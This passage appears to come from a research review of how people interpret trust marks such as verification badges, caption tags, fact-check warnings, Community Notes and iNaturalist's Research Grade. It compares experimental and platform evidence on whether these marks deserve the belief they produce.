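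Unlike Li and colleagues, McDonnell and her co-authors also checked captions against the sound. They examined 300 videos with embedded captions, half from the feed that TikTok shows to new users and half from hashtags such as #Deaf and #Disability. They found at least one error in 19.7% of the videos. In the faulty videos that were still online when they counted, an average of 7.9% of words were wrong, missing or added. The interviewees likewise noticed mistakes but could generally follow what people were saying.

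The nine interviewees' confidence in TikTok captions therefore seems broadly justified, though they did not necessarily watch videos like those in the sample. It is less clear that visible care predicts accuracy. Creators of videos about deafness and disability have the most reason to care about captions, but 24% of their videos contained a caption error, compared with 15.3% of the general videos. With 150 videos in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that committed creators make fewer mistakes.

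The researchers recorded deliberate differences between captions and speech separately from errors. Another 18.3% of videos had these, mostly to disguise swear words. Only seven of the 300 videos had captions for non-human sounds, such as a dog barking. The interviewees mostly did not mind the lack of these captions. They wanted captions for important sounds, but several found captions for background music a nuisance on a small screen.

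They were more divided about automatic captions, which TikTok introduced in April 2021. One woman thought they had made almost all videos accessible. A man said he would rather have a live person than "the kind of robotic one". A third recalled spending half a video trying to make sense of one mistake, which turned out to be the name of the person the video was about.

### How well caption users can judge captions

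P13 judges captions by previewing them, and TikTok viewers generally think captions are good enough. Both judgments are only as reliable as people's ability to recognise bad captions. Two studies from Gallaudet University, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Washington, tested this ability with clips from American television.

For *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024), Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues showed 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people 20 silent clips. Sixteen had the captions from the live broadcast, including any delay, and the other four had captions from a professional service that claims 99% accuracy. Participants did not know that these four were different. On a seven-point scale, they rated the live captions 3.09 on average and the professional ones 5.28. Even so, at least some participants reported errors in each clip, and half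 of the participants did so for two of the four professional clips.

A larger follow-up removed the delay and left the sound on. The 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants again rated professional captions higher, so they could tell better captions from worse ones even without the delay. But the 17 hearing participants saw a much bigger difference in the number of errors. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues infer that people who follow the speech by ear notice mistakes more easily. Previewing captions therefore helps a deaf viewer judge their quality, but a hearing reviewer could judge it better.

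The second study is recent enough to cover current speech recognition. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) collected 4,832 ratings from 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Participants watched clips of live television with either the broadcaster's captions, most of them probably made by people, or automatic captions from a company that supplies broadcasters. Each kind appeared both in sync with the speech and with its typical delay, usually 7 to 12 seconds for the broadcaster's captions and about 2 seconds for the automatic ones.

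| Captions | Average rating in time with speech (1–7) | Average rating with typical delay (1–7) | Word error rate | Clips that met the standard for good captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 5.09 | 3.66 | 33.8% | 11 of 70 |
| Automatic | 5.20 | 4.81 | 17.2% | 4 of 70 |

The word error rate counts every wrong, missing or added word equally. The broadcast captions had about twice the rate of the automatic ones, yet viewers rated the two almost the same when neither was delayed. A delay, which anyone can notice, lowered the rating of the broadcast captions by 1.4 points.

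One explanation is that broadcast captions often left out whole stretches of speech, and viewers who didn't hear the speech may not have realised it was missing. But the ratings may also have been fair. The last column of the table comes from a different measure, for which trained evaluators grade each error by how much harm it does and also consider punctuation and speaker names. On that measure, the broadcast captions scored slightly better than the automatic ones, at 95.3 against 94.3 out of 100, so many of the omissions may have been harmless.

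The more worrying result is that viewers' ratings followed the measured errors much less closely for automatic captions than for broadcast captions, where the match was fairly close. Part of the reason may be that the automatic captions varied less in quality, so viewers had smaller differences to notice. Another possible reason is that speech recognition now produces mistakes that read naturally. If so, caption users are losing some of their ability to check captions for themselves and will depend more on marks of some kind. Blind people who read AI descriptions of photographs are in a similar position.

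These ratings also give viewers less reason to wish for a human captioner. In both Gallaudet experiments, viewers rated captions that were in time with the speech at a little over 5, whether they came from a professional service or an automatic system. Live captions that people had to type or dictate under time pressure often arrived late. An origin label reading "captioned by a person" would cover both careful and hurried professionals.

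### Badges, panels and citations on videos

Viewers can also take a mark about one thing as evidence about another. Hughes, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Viblio*, where they asked 12 YouTube users, mostly students, to think aloud while choosing between videos on topics such as climate change and COVID vaccines. All 12 considered whether they knew the channel, what it was called and how professional the video looked.

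YouTube puts a check mark beside the names of verified channels as an identity badge, and does not examine a channel's videos before granting it. One student, who understood this fairly well, thought the badge had little to do with whether the content was valid but made a scam less likely. But a woman between 45 and 60 felt sure, because a channel was verified, that it was not "providing false information".

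The same woman misunderstood a panel that YouTube displays under videos about COVID-19, with a link to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). YouTube adds the panel to accurate and inaccurate videos alike because the topic attracts misinformation. She thought it showed where the video had got its information, which made the video "a little more trustworthy" to her. The panel could therefore make a false video more believable. Another participant said he usually ignored such boxes because he assumed they were advertisements.

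One participant made both of the serious mistakes, so the interviews show that such misreadings occur and how people arrive at them, but not how common they are. The participants also knew that the study was about misinformation and had been told to explain their choices. At home they might pay less attention to a badge, or be influenced by it without being able to say so. Randomised experiments can detect that kind of influence, and their results may differ from what people say about badges.

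Hughes and colleagues then built Viblio, a browser extension that lets any viewer attach a citation to a moment in a YouTube video. A colour shows whether the source supports the video (green), refutes it (red) or adds information (blue). Twelve new participants used it for about two weeks on 25 videos. They rated each video's credibility from 1 to 5 before watching it and again after watching it and looking at the citations.

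Average ratings rose for most videos, by as much as a full point for a news report about a court ruling on an abortion pill. They fell for three, including a video by the activist group Project Veritas that alleged ballot fraud, which dropped from 2.5 to 1.9. The citations may have helped viewers tell reliable videos from unreliable ones. One participant said they helped him confirm the facts in a Fox News report, which may be true for him. But nobody watched the same videos without citations, so the study can't show whether ratings changed because of the citations or simply because people had now seen the videos.

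Nine of the 12 participants opened five or fewer sources during the whole study, while the most active opened 35. Viblio displays a source's title and usually a short description, so people could learn something without clicking, but most of them seldom checked whether a source supported the claim beside it. One woman said she would distrust many citations on political videos, because "you can find a headline supporting almost anything". In the earlier interviews, another participant suggested that a large number of citations might be a warning that a video was disputed. The same mark can therefore raise one reader's confidence and lower another's, so an average effect of zero would not mean that readers had ignored it.

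### Trust in a whole site: readers of Wikipedia

Wikipedia readers may have an opinion of the site before they see a mark on an article. The older people interviewed for *Turned 70?* (2017) all used Wikipedia regularly and considered it broader and more detailed than a traditional encyclopedia. They became doubtful when the interviewers asked about its credibility, and supported their doubts with phrases such as "I heard" and "somebody told me". They knew little about how Wikipedia works or who edits its articles.

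One of them said that everybody around them called Wikipedia unreliable, but added, "so far I haven't encountered any substantial errors". That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people mostly look up things they don't know and so would recognise few of the errors they met, much as a deaf viewer recognises few errors in fluent captions. The doubts were no better founded, since they came from other people who may never have checked an article either. These readers said they distrusted Wikipedia but kept using it, so their stated trust would have been a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

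Doubting a whole site also doesn't help a reader choose between its articles. The readers in *I'm comfortable with it* (Smith, 2023) seem to have been more selective. Smith interviewed 21 people about Wikipedia's health articles and found that their trust depended on the context, came with conditions and reflected their personal experience. Selective trust protects readers only if the articles they believe are the more accurate ones, and someone would have to check the articles to find that out.

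## What badges and labels do to belief in randomised experiments

Morris and colleagues (2012), in *Tweeting is Believing?*, asked Twitter users which features they considered when deciding whether to believe a tweet, and the verification seal, or blue check, came out as highly influential. But the question was about tweets in general, and they left the seal out of their controlled experiment, as Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, point out. Asking about badges also makes people think about them, which they may never do while scrolling.

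A randomised experiment avoids this problem. If people shown a post with a badge believe the post more than people shown it without one, the badge is the likely reason, even if nobody would have mentioned it in an interview.

### Posts with and without a blue check

Vaidya and colleagues recruited 748 people in 2017 and another 2,041 in 2018 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the 2018 experiment, each person saw one of seven tweets from invented accounts: a restaurant critic's praise or complaint, a report of bacteria in soda fountains, a forecast of higher grocery bills from a trade association or a couple, or a warning about coffee from "Mark Shields, MD" or plain "Mark Shields". Each tweet appeared with Twitter's check, with the words "Verified account" or with no mark, which made 21 conditions of 94 to 100 people each.

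Vaidya and colleagues asked people whether the tweet made them more or less likely to do something, such as eat at the restaurant or change how much coffee they drank, because asking whether they believed it could have given away the study's purpose. With the check, 53.1% said they were more likely to act on the tweet, compared with 53.8% with the words and 51.2% with no mark. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the first experiment had found no effect either. A small effect is still possible, because the margin of error for the check runs from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about seven.

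Many participants had not noticed the badge. When they later saw two versions of their tweet side by side, 57% picked, with at least some confidence, the one they had seen, and only 33% were very sure. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. When participants explained in their own words how they had responded to the tweet, 71% mentioned its content and 1.4% mentioned the badge or its absence.

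When asked to define the badge, 74% of them correctly said that it confirmed the account holder's identity, and about 6% thought it marked a trustworthy source. The YouTube viewer who told Hughes and colleagues that a verified channel would not give false information may therefore be in a small minority.

Neely and Witkowski (2024), in *Social Media Authentication and Users' Assessments of Health Information*, asked about belief directly. In August 2023 they showed 534 adults in Florida two real posts by doctors on X, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about a study of measles vaccines and autism. For each post, about half saw the original with its check, and the others saw a copy after the researchers had removed the check. With the check, 58.3% were at least somewhat confident that the COVID-19 post was accurate, compared with 55.2% without it. The figures for the measles post were 59.9%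 and 54.7%.

Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 267 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real rise of five points. Together, the two studies suggest that a check on a single post adds a few points of belief at most. People's existing views mattered far more. Participants who trusted public health officials "a lot" had 14 times the odds of believing the COVID-19 post as those who didn't trust them at all. People who ignored the check may not have been missing useful evidence, since anyone could buy one by August 2023.

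### Two posts that contradict each other

The badge made a clearer difference when people had to compare two similar posts. In *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta* (2024), Powers, Gravel and colleagues showed 1,600 Americans a pair of contradictory posts, only one of which had a badge. Some saw two accounts claiming to be the same police department, one warning of a bomb threat and the other denying it. Others saw two doctors disagree about whether coffee was linked to a disease the researchers had invented.

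Powers and colleagues chose at random which post got the badge, so if the badge had no influence, participants should have chosen the two posts equally often. Instead, 44% thought the verified post was probably or definitely right, 24% chose the unverified one, and 32% said either could be right.

Powers and colleagues treat "either" as the correct answer because verified accounts can post false information. That seems too strict for the police posts. If a platform has checked the identity of only one of two accounts that claim to be the police, that account is more likely to be the real one, and the real police are more likely to know about a bomb. The argument is much weaker for the doctors, since proof of a doctor's name does little to show who is right about coffee. Participants did favour the verified account more in the police pair than in the doctor pair.

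Participants were less discerning about how accounts earned the badge. When Powers and colleagues ran the survey, Facebook checked government documents before giving out a badge, while Twitter required only a working phone number and a subscription. Many participants knew the difference. Of those who saw posts in Facebook's format, 54% said that Facebook confirmed users' identities, but only 25% of those who saw Twitter's format said the same of Twitter. Yet 44% favoured the verified post on each platform, whereas calibrated readers would have relied less on Twitter's badge because its check was weaker.

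Participants then read a hypothetical rule for awarding badges and judged the same two posts again. Each rule combined one option from each of the three pairs in this table:

| Part of the rule | Thought the verified post was probably or definitely right | Found the rule at least slightly acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID required | 78.0% | 60.0% |
| Phone number or email enough | 72.0% | 46.9% |
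| Well-known accounts only | 80.8% | 58.5% |
| Open to anyone | 69.3% | 48.4% |
| Free | 76.8% | 64.0% |
| Monthly fee | 73.2% | 43.1% |

Each person read a randomly assigned rule, so the differences within each pair show that people take the procedure into account when they have just read about it. They trusted the badge more if the platform required ID or limited badges to well-known accounts. They disliked the fee, but their judgement of the posts differed only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance.

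The overall increase is harder to interpret. The share favouring the verified post rose from 44% to about 75%, and it was 72% even under the rule that required only a phone number or email address. But by then the researchers had asked everyone to define verification and comment on a rule for it, so participants had good reason to think the badge was supposed to matter.

### Badges that confirm expertise

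Readers learn little about what a stranger knows from a badge that confirms only the stranger's name, so *Virtual lab coats* (Geels, Graßl and colleagues, 2024) tested a badge that confirmed where the author worked. In the first experiment, in August 2021, 525 people in Britain each saw one tweet by an unknown author, either the coffee warning or the grocery forecast, with wording taken from Vaidya and colleagues. The author had no badge, an identity badge or a credential badge confirming employment at University College Hospital.

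The tweet then disappeared from the screen, and participants rated how accurate, believable and authentic it was. The identity badge raised belief in the coffee warning but had no clear effect on the grocery forecast. The hospital badge raised belief in both, although working in a hospital does not qualify someone to predict food prices. Geels and colleagues call this a "virtual lab coat effect".

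They repeated the experiment in December 2022 with a generic post design and two new claims, one about screening elderly people for a heart rhythm disorder to prevent strokes and the other about cyberattacks on connected cars. Neither badge had a clear effect on belief in the message at first sight. But the 491 people in the analysis were spread over ten conditions, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the first.

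In both experiments, participants then read an explanation of the badges, saw the same post again and gave new ratings. This time the badges had large effects. In the second experiment, on a scale where zero means no difference from a post without a badge, the medical credential raised belief by 2.0 for the heart post and 1.6 for the post about cars. The identity badge raised it by 1.1 and 1.2, respectively.

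Geels and colleagues regard extra trust in an irrelevant credential as a reasoning error. Some extra trust may be reasonable, because an author whose employer is shown has more to lose by lying than an anonymous one. But that argument applies equally to the medical post, where the author's expertise should add further trust. The gap between 2.0 and 1.6 is small if expertise should matter, though the margins of error are wide.

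A signature below a post may help readers notice whether the author's credential is relevant. In the second experiment, some posts had a signature confirming the author's medical expertise. After the explanation, the signature raised belief by 2.0 for the heart post but by only 0.5 for the post about cars, an increase that could be due to chance. Geels and colleagues had expected readers to connect the credential with the claim more readily if they read the claim first.

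Much of the effect after the explanation came from lower ratings for posts without a badge. This looks like spillover, because the explanation gave participants a reason to wonder why the author of such a post had no badge. Bayes' rule supports some loss of trust in these posts if reliable authors are more likely to have badges. But participants had no information about how common badges were among reliable authors, so they couldn't work out how large the loss should be.

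### Warnings and notes on the content itself

Warnings on content have had more consistent effects than badges on authors. *When Facebook, Twitter flag posts as 'unverified,' readers listen* (2021) reports on an experiment in which flagging a health article as containing unverified information made people much less likely to believe it. The author's credentials made no significant difference.

Readers' trust in a warning may also depend on its source. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, four true and four false. One group saw no warnings. The other four saw a warning on every false post, attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool, depending on the group.

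All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false posts, by between a fifth and a third of a point on a five-point scale. The AI warning had the largest effect and the platform's had the smallest, but the differences between sources were too small to be reliable across all participants. Among people who distrusted news organisations, however, the AI warning had more than twice the effect of warnings from fact-checkers or other users. One of Horne's participants wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media".

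That experiment ran in May 2023, and views of AI may have changed since. It still suggests that an AI fact-check note could persuade people whom human fact-checkers struggle to reach. Whether that is good for them depends on how often the note is right, and all of Horne's warnings were right.

Unlike a bare warning, Community Notes, the successor to Twitter's Birdwatch programme, gives reasons in short explanations written by volunteers, usually with links to sources. For *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) asked 1,810 Americans to rate 36 posts, half of which were misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts had no mark, a bare flag from expert fact-checkers, a bare flag from community fact-checkers or a real community note.

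| Mark on misleading posts | Trust in the fact-check (0–1) | Rise in how misleading the post seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community note | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare, because both marks come from the community but only the note gives an explanation. The explanation raised trust in the fact-check and made people more likely to recognise misleading posts. The notes increased trust among both Biden and Trump supporters, although Biden supporters trusted them more.

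Expert flags did slightly better than community flags in the experiment, so it does not show that people prefer volunteers to experts. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that Drolsbach and colleagues did not test explanations by professional fact-checkers, which might have done as well as the notes or better.

The notes were also a favourable selection, because X users with diverse viewpoints had already rated them helpful. Corrections by ordinary users do not always work so well. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, an experiment with 3,000 people, short replies from other users reduced belief in misinformation only slightly in Brazil and India, and often not significantly. The effects in the United Kingdom were even smaller.

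Links to related news articles can also serve as the explanation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Kankham and Hou in which both community notes and these links reduced belief in misleading posts. The notes worked better against positive rumours and the links against negative ones.

### Why the results for badges disagree

Some experiments found that badges had almost no effect, and others found a large one. This may be because people often overlook badges. If only half of readers notice a badge, its average effect will be about half its effect on those who do. Overlooked badges probably explain part of the weak result for blue checks, but Vaidya and colleagues saw no sign of an effect even among people who correctly remembered whether their tweet had a badge.

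The experiments on credentials don't fit this explanation well either. In the first, only 38.5% of participants could say which badge they had seen, yet the badges affected belief. In the second, 72.9% recognised the right version, but belief in the message did not clearly change until after the explanation. Better recognition did not come with a larger effect, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the second memory test included pictures, which made it easier.

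What a badge confirms also matters. In the first experiment by Geels and colleagues, the hospital badge raised belief in the grocery forecast and the identity badge did not, although both groups read the same words. But Vaidya and colleagues found that adding "MD", also a sign of competence, to Mark Shields's name did not change how people responded to his coffee warning. Anyone can type those letters into a profile, so readers may have given them less weight than a checked credential. That can't explain why, in the second experiment by Geels and colleagues, the hospital badge had no clear effect on belief in the message when people first saw it.

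Badges had much larger effects after participants read about them, both in the two experiments by Geels and colleagues and in the one by Powers and colleagues. This is the most consistent pattern in the badge results, but we can't attribute all of it to better understanding. None of these experiments had a group that judged the post again without reading about badges, and some participants may have changed their answers because they had worked out what the researchers were studying.

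Explaining a badge also appears to do little to correct misunderstandings. When Vaidya and colleagues showed participants Twitter's official definition, the share who correctly mentioned identity rose from 74% to 84%, but the share who wrongly mentioned reliability also rose, from 5.9% to 6.9%. That second increase could be chance, but the increase from 5.8% to 9.4% in the earlier experiment probably was not. An explanation can therefore draw attention to a badge without teaching people its limits. A platform that advertises its badges, or an account that points to its own, may have a similar effect.

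The remaining difference is what the researchers measured. A question about behaviour can miss a change in belief, because somebody who drinks one cup of coffee a day could fully believe the warning about four cups and have nothing to change. Geels and colleagues asked about belief in the same coffee claim and found that the identity badge raised it. Their results for sharing were inconclusive. Horne likewise found only a weak correlation, 0.3, between trusting a false post and being willing to share it.

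Attitudes may be even harder to change. *Popularity or Partisanship* (Arceneaux et al., 2025) found that signs of a credible source did not by themselves affect the political attitudes of teenagers or adults who read tweets.

A choice between two posts is much more sensitive to small differences in confidence. Someone who thinks the verified doctor is only slightly more likely to be right can still answer "probably the verified one". Similarly, the deaf viewer in the first section can reasonably pick the tagged video without expecting perfect captions. The 20-point lead for verified posts could therefore reflect a small change in confidence. But the type of question can't explain everything, because Neely and Witkowski asked directly about accuracy and found no significant effect.

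Two of the four explanations account for most of the disagreement: some studies drew attention to the badge by explaining it, and the studies measured different outcomes. The small effects found by Vaidya and colleagues and by Neely and Witkowski are probably the better guide to ordinary scrolling, where nobody explains the badge and no rival post appears beside it. Larger experiments could test this. Lachat's *Effects of source verification on social media engagement, perceived news accuracy* describes two preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their plans in advance) in the United States, with more than 5,000 respondents in total. Respondents used a simulated social media site with different ways of verifying sources, and the experiments measured engagement and perceived accuracy. The conference abstract gives no results.

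### Whether the added belief was deserved

A rise in belief can be justified, so researchers can't tell whether a mark inflates trust unless they know which claims are true. They also need to test the mark on both true and false claims to learn whether it helps people tell them apart.

Most of the badge experiments can't show whether badges help people tell true claims from false ones. Neely and Witkowski deliberately left open whether the doctors' posts were accurate, and Powers and colleagues used invented events and an invented disease. Geels and colleagues acknowledge that the coffee warning in their first experiment was false, so the badges made people more confident in a false claim. In the second experiment they replaced it with a true medical claim, but they also changed the other claim, the design of the posts and several questions, so the difference in results can't be attributed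 to the claim's accuracy.

The experiments by Horne and by Drolsbach and colleagues included true posts as well as false or misleading ones, but put warnings only on the false or misleading ones. The warnings were never wrong, so a reader who knew this would have rejected every marked post. By that standard, people gave the warnings too little weight. In the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, unmarked misleading posts scored 0.73 for misleadingness on a scale from 0 to 1, and a community note raised this by only about 0.10. But nobody had told participants that the warnings were always right, and real notes and flags can be wrong. These experiments show that correct warnings help people recognise false posts, but not how many people would reject a true post because of a mistaken warning.

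A mark that raises belief can also be wrong. People who spread disinformation often attribute it to a reputable source to make it more credible, as Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues point out when introducing their experiment with 2,580 UK WhatsApp users (*Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, 2025). Because anyone can type a source's name into a forwarded message, the name is a conventional signal and could make falsehoods harder to pick out.

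*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports preregistered experiments in which people were better at telling true news from false when they could see where it came from. That benefit would shrink if people who spread false stories could freely use the names of trusted sources.

Making false claims expensive can discourage such borrowing. In *Truth Warrants*, Nichols (2025) tested a feature that lets social media users accept financial responsibility for the truth of what they share. As in Spence's theory, the offer should appeal more to people with accurate news, because they expect to lose less money. Across three large studies, the feature raised both the quality of the news people shared and how accurate others thought it was. The mark would still have inflated readers' trust if their confidence rose by more than the quality did.

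## How accurate marked content is on working platforms

Working platforms assign marks through a vote, a payment or an automatic filter, whereas in an experiment researchers choose which posts carry them. Measuring how well a platform's mark indicates accuracy therefore requires checking real items with and without it.

iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wild plants, animals and fungi, has run such checks several times on its "Research Grade" status.

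### How a sighting becomes "Research Grade"

On iNaturalist, users post photos or sound recordings, and other users suggest the species. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, a record with a date, a location and a photo or sound of a wild organism counts as "Needs ID" until more than two thirds of the people who have identified it agree on a species. At least two people have to agree, and the observer can be one of them.

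Suppose a walker posts a butterfly as a painted lady and one other user agrees. Two out of two is enough, so the record becomes Research Grade. If a third user identifies it as a West Coast lady, agreement falls to exactly two thirds. The mark requires more than two thirds, so the record goes back to "Needs ID". A fourth user who agrees with the walker raises agreement to three quarters and restores the mark.

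A record can also reach Research Grade at a coarser level, such as genus, if users vote that nobody could identify it more precisely. Users can remove the mark by voting for reasons unrelated to the name, such as an implausible location or a photo altered with AI.

The rule counts every identifier equally, so two beginners can give a record the mark, and one beginner can remove it from a record that two specialists agreed on.

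### How often Research Grade records are right

For its first accuracy experiment, in January 2024, iNaturalist drew 1,000 records at random from the whole site and invited 1,232 users to check them. Each had made at least three "improving" identifications of the species they were asked to check, meaning they were the first to suggest a name that other users then accepted. Of those invited, 887 took part, and an average of four people checked each record. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that of the 534 Research Grade records in the sample, 95% were correct, 2% were incorrect and 3% were uncertain. The true accuracy could be as high as 98% if all the uncertain records were correct.

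Later rounds produced similar accuracy estimates. The estimate was 97% in the second round and 95% in the third, which used 10,000 records (iNaturalist, 2024). It was also 95% in the fourth (iNaturalist, *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway*, 2024), by which time users had checked 12,464 Research Grade records.

In the second round, iNaturalist estimated that 79% of unmarked "Needs ID" records were correct, so the odds of a correct name were about 32 to 1 with the mark and 4 to 1 without it. But the comparison mixes precise and vague names, and vague names are much more common among unmarked records. A record labeled only "flies" can count as correct, although it is little use to somebody who wants to know the species.

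A study of plants in Western Australia allows a fairer comparison. Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* reports that Mesaglio and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 experts to review iNaturalist records from three national parks. About 7,000 of the records already had a species name. The experts found that 97% of the Research Grade names were right, compared with 88% of the others. Overall, 92% of the names were right. A reader who accepted only Research Grade names would therefore cut the error rate from 8% to 3%, but would ignore many correct names that lacked a second opinion. Most of the errors were small, with 83% of the wrong names at least in the right genus.

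A reader who gives a random Research Grade record a 95% chance of being right is therefore about calibrated, while treating the mark as proof is overconfident by a few percentage points. iNaturalist didn't ask readers which way they interpret the mark.

### Reasons to doubt the 95%

The people who checked the records could see each other's answers and the names that earlier users had given. Several participants asked for a blind test. iNaturalist's staff replied that they would need one to measure the checkers' skill, but not the accuracy of the records. That is true only if the checkers are always right, which iNaturalist assumes in its method. If an unsure checker accepts a wrong name on the screen, the record is counted as correct. This kind of mistake can only raise the accuracy estimate, although iNaturalist argues that checkers' mistakes could just as well lower it. The low rate of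 disagreement between checkers, 1.6% in the first round and 1.2% in the second, is not very reassuring because they could see each other's answers.

One participant also criticised how iNaturalist chose the checkers. If many users wrongly call a beetle species A, the checkers chosen for their record of identifying species A may include people who make that mistake. iNaturalist might never invite specialists in the beetle's true species.

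*Identification Quality On iNaturalist* describes an earlier test that put the accuracy of Research Grade records at about 85%, with 91% for birds and much lower figures for some other groups. The methods differed, so the gap doesn't mean the site improved by ten points. The Western Australian result supports the higher estimate, at least for plants, because the reviewers there were botanists with qualifications from outside the site. However, they knew the region, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users.

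The average also depends heavily on common, easily recognised species, such as mallards and monarch butterflies. In the third round, only 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a margin of error from 68% to 91%. After four rounds, iNaturalist still had too few records of rare species to estimate their accuracy confidently. A reader who applies the 95% average to a mushroom is therefore probably overconfident, and may have more at stake than someone identifying a bird.

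Some photographs don't show enough to identify the species. *A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations* looked at 957 records of 36 marine species, such as small crustaceans and algae, that were non-native or of uncertain origin. The researchers could not score 37.4% of the records for confidence, because the photo or recording was poor or because only a molecular test can identify the species. Two users can still agree on a name for such a record, but a third would have no better basis for correcting them.

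A correct name can also become wrong later. In Western Australia, 28.9% of the names in the plant genus *Geleznowia* were wrong. Botanists recognised only one species there until 2020 but now recognise seven, so identifying the genus is no longer enough to name the species.

### When both users follow the same AI

iNaturalist's software suggests species from a photo, and users can accept a suggestion with a click. An icon then appears beside the identification. As iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion* warns, the icon doesn't reveal whether the user relied on the AI or already knew the species and wanted to save typing.

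The difference matters because two matching identifications are much stronger evidence if the second person examined the photograph independently. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 snail photographs, the AI suggests the right species for 800, and every observer accepts its suggestion. A careful second user would confirm 90% of the right names and 10% of the wrong ones, while a careless one would click "agree" on everything.

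| Second users | Right names marked | Wrong names marked | Accuracy given the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| Half careful, half careless | 760 | 110 | 87% |
| All careless | 800 | 200 | 80% |

In the last row, marked content is no more accurate than the AI alone, yet readers see two people in agreement. The review is nominal, as it was with the YouTube creators who published volunteers' captions without reading them.

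*iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that the site's AI typically suggests European or North American species even for snails photographed in Brazil, and that other users then confirm the mistake. The paper attributes the problem partly to the site's ranking of users by number of identifications, which rewards people it calls "clickers".

The accuracy experiments sampled the whole site, so their 95% figure reflects any errors of this kind. But tropical snails are a tiny part of the sample, and a group that small could have a serious problem without noticeably changing the average. The checkers could also use the AI's suggestions, which might lead them to the same wrong name.

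Errors in Research Grade names can also get back into image-recognition software, because developers train models on those names. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*, a 2021 paper on one such dataset, treats the names as correct but acknowledges that their accuracy might be "closer to 95% or 85%". The paper presents a separate collection of images for testing models, built partly to avoid relying on these names.

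### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

On a political question, a vote like iNaturalist's would let the larger side decide. Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checks on X, uses a rule that gives weight to agreement between raters who usually disagree. X's software looks for a pattern in all the ratings so far and predicts each one as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

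Here μ is the average rating, and i(rater) is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from the ratings, so their product is positive when the viewpoints match. The remaining term, i(note), measures how helpful raters find the note regardless of their viewpoint. As a basic rule, X shows the note to everyone once i(note) reaches 0.40.

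When 60 out of 100 raters call a note helpful, the note has a much better chance of being shown if 30 of them come from each side than if 50 come from one side. In the second case, the software attributes most of the note's popularity to shared viewpoint, and the note probably stays hidden.

Agreement across viewpoints is harder to rig by organising one's friends, but raters are still agreeing that a note is helpful, not that it is accurate, and people on both sides can share a mistake. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination*, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 visible notes and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. That is a high figure for a contentious subject, but it covers only one topic, on which medical evidence can settle many claims. Without a similar check of rejected notes, we also can't tell how much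 of the accuracy came from the vote and how much from the volunteers who wrote the notes.

The distinction became more important in 2025, when X began to let AI systems write notes. Human raters still decide which ones appear. Suppose they approve 20% of accurate notes and 2% of inaccurate ones. If 80% of proposed notes are accurate, then by Bayes' rule about 98% of visible notes are accurate. If many poor AI drafts lowered the share of accurate proposals to 50%, the same approval rates would make about 91% of visible notes accurate. Better drafts would raise the accuracy of visible notes. An audit from before 2025 is therefore a weak guide to the accuracy of the notes people see now.

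### Marks that attract the wrong producers

A mark can also be more common on bad items than on good ones. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites with and without the seal, using a security company's tests for problems such as spyware and spam. About 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of the others. Dishonest sites had more to gain from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. BBBOnline, a rival seal with stricter requirements, did somewhat better.

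About 95% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, the same as the accuracy of Research Grade records. But the Research Grade mark should raise a reader's confidence, while the TRUSTe seal should have lowered it slightly. To know this, a visitor would also have needed the figure for uncertified sites.

A "verified purchase" tag on a shopping site shows that the reviewer bought the product, but not that the review is an honest opinion. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got their money back from the seller.

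A badge may change how its owner behaves. *Cure or Poison?*, a study by Min-Seok Pang of Temple University and colleagues, used data from Weibo, a Chinese social network that investigates posts users report as fake and publishes the results. According to Gizmodo, the researchers started with about 5,000 users whom Weibo had caught posting fake news and collected detailed histories for roughly 1,335 of them. They excluded political posts, where censorship could have influenced Weibo's verdicts, and checked 200 of the remaining posts themselves.

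Users posted less fake news after Weibo verified their identity without giving them a badge, presumably because they knew that others could trace the posts to them. Verification with a badge did not reduce fake news, and users who volunteered for it posted more afterwards. Pang and colleagues suggest that some people wanted the badge to make their fake news more credible. If so, the badge may not have caused the increase, because people who already planned to post more fake news had a reason to apply for it.

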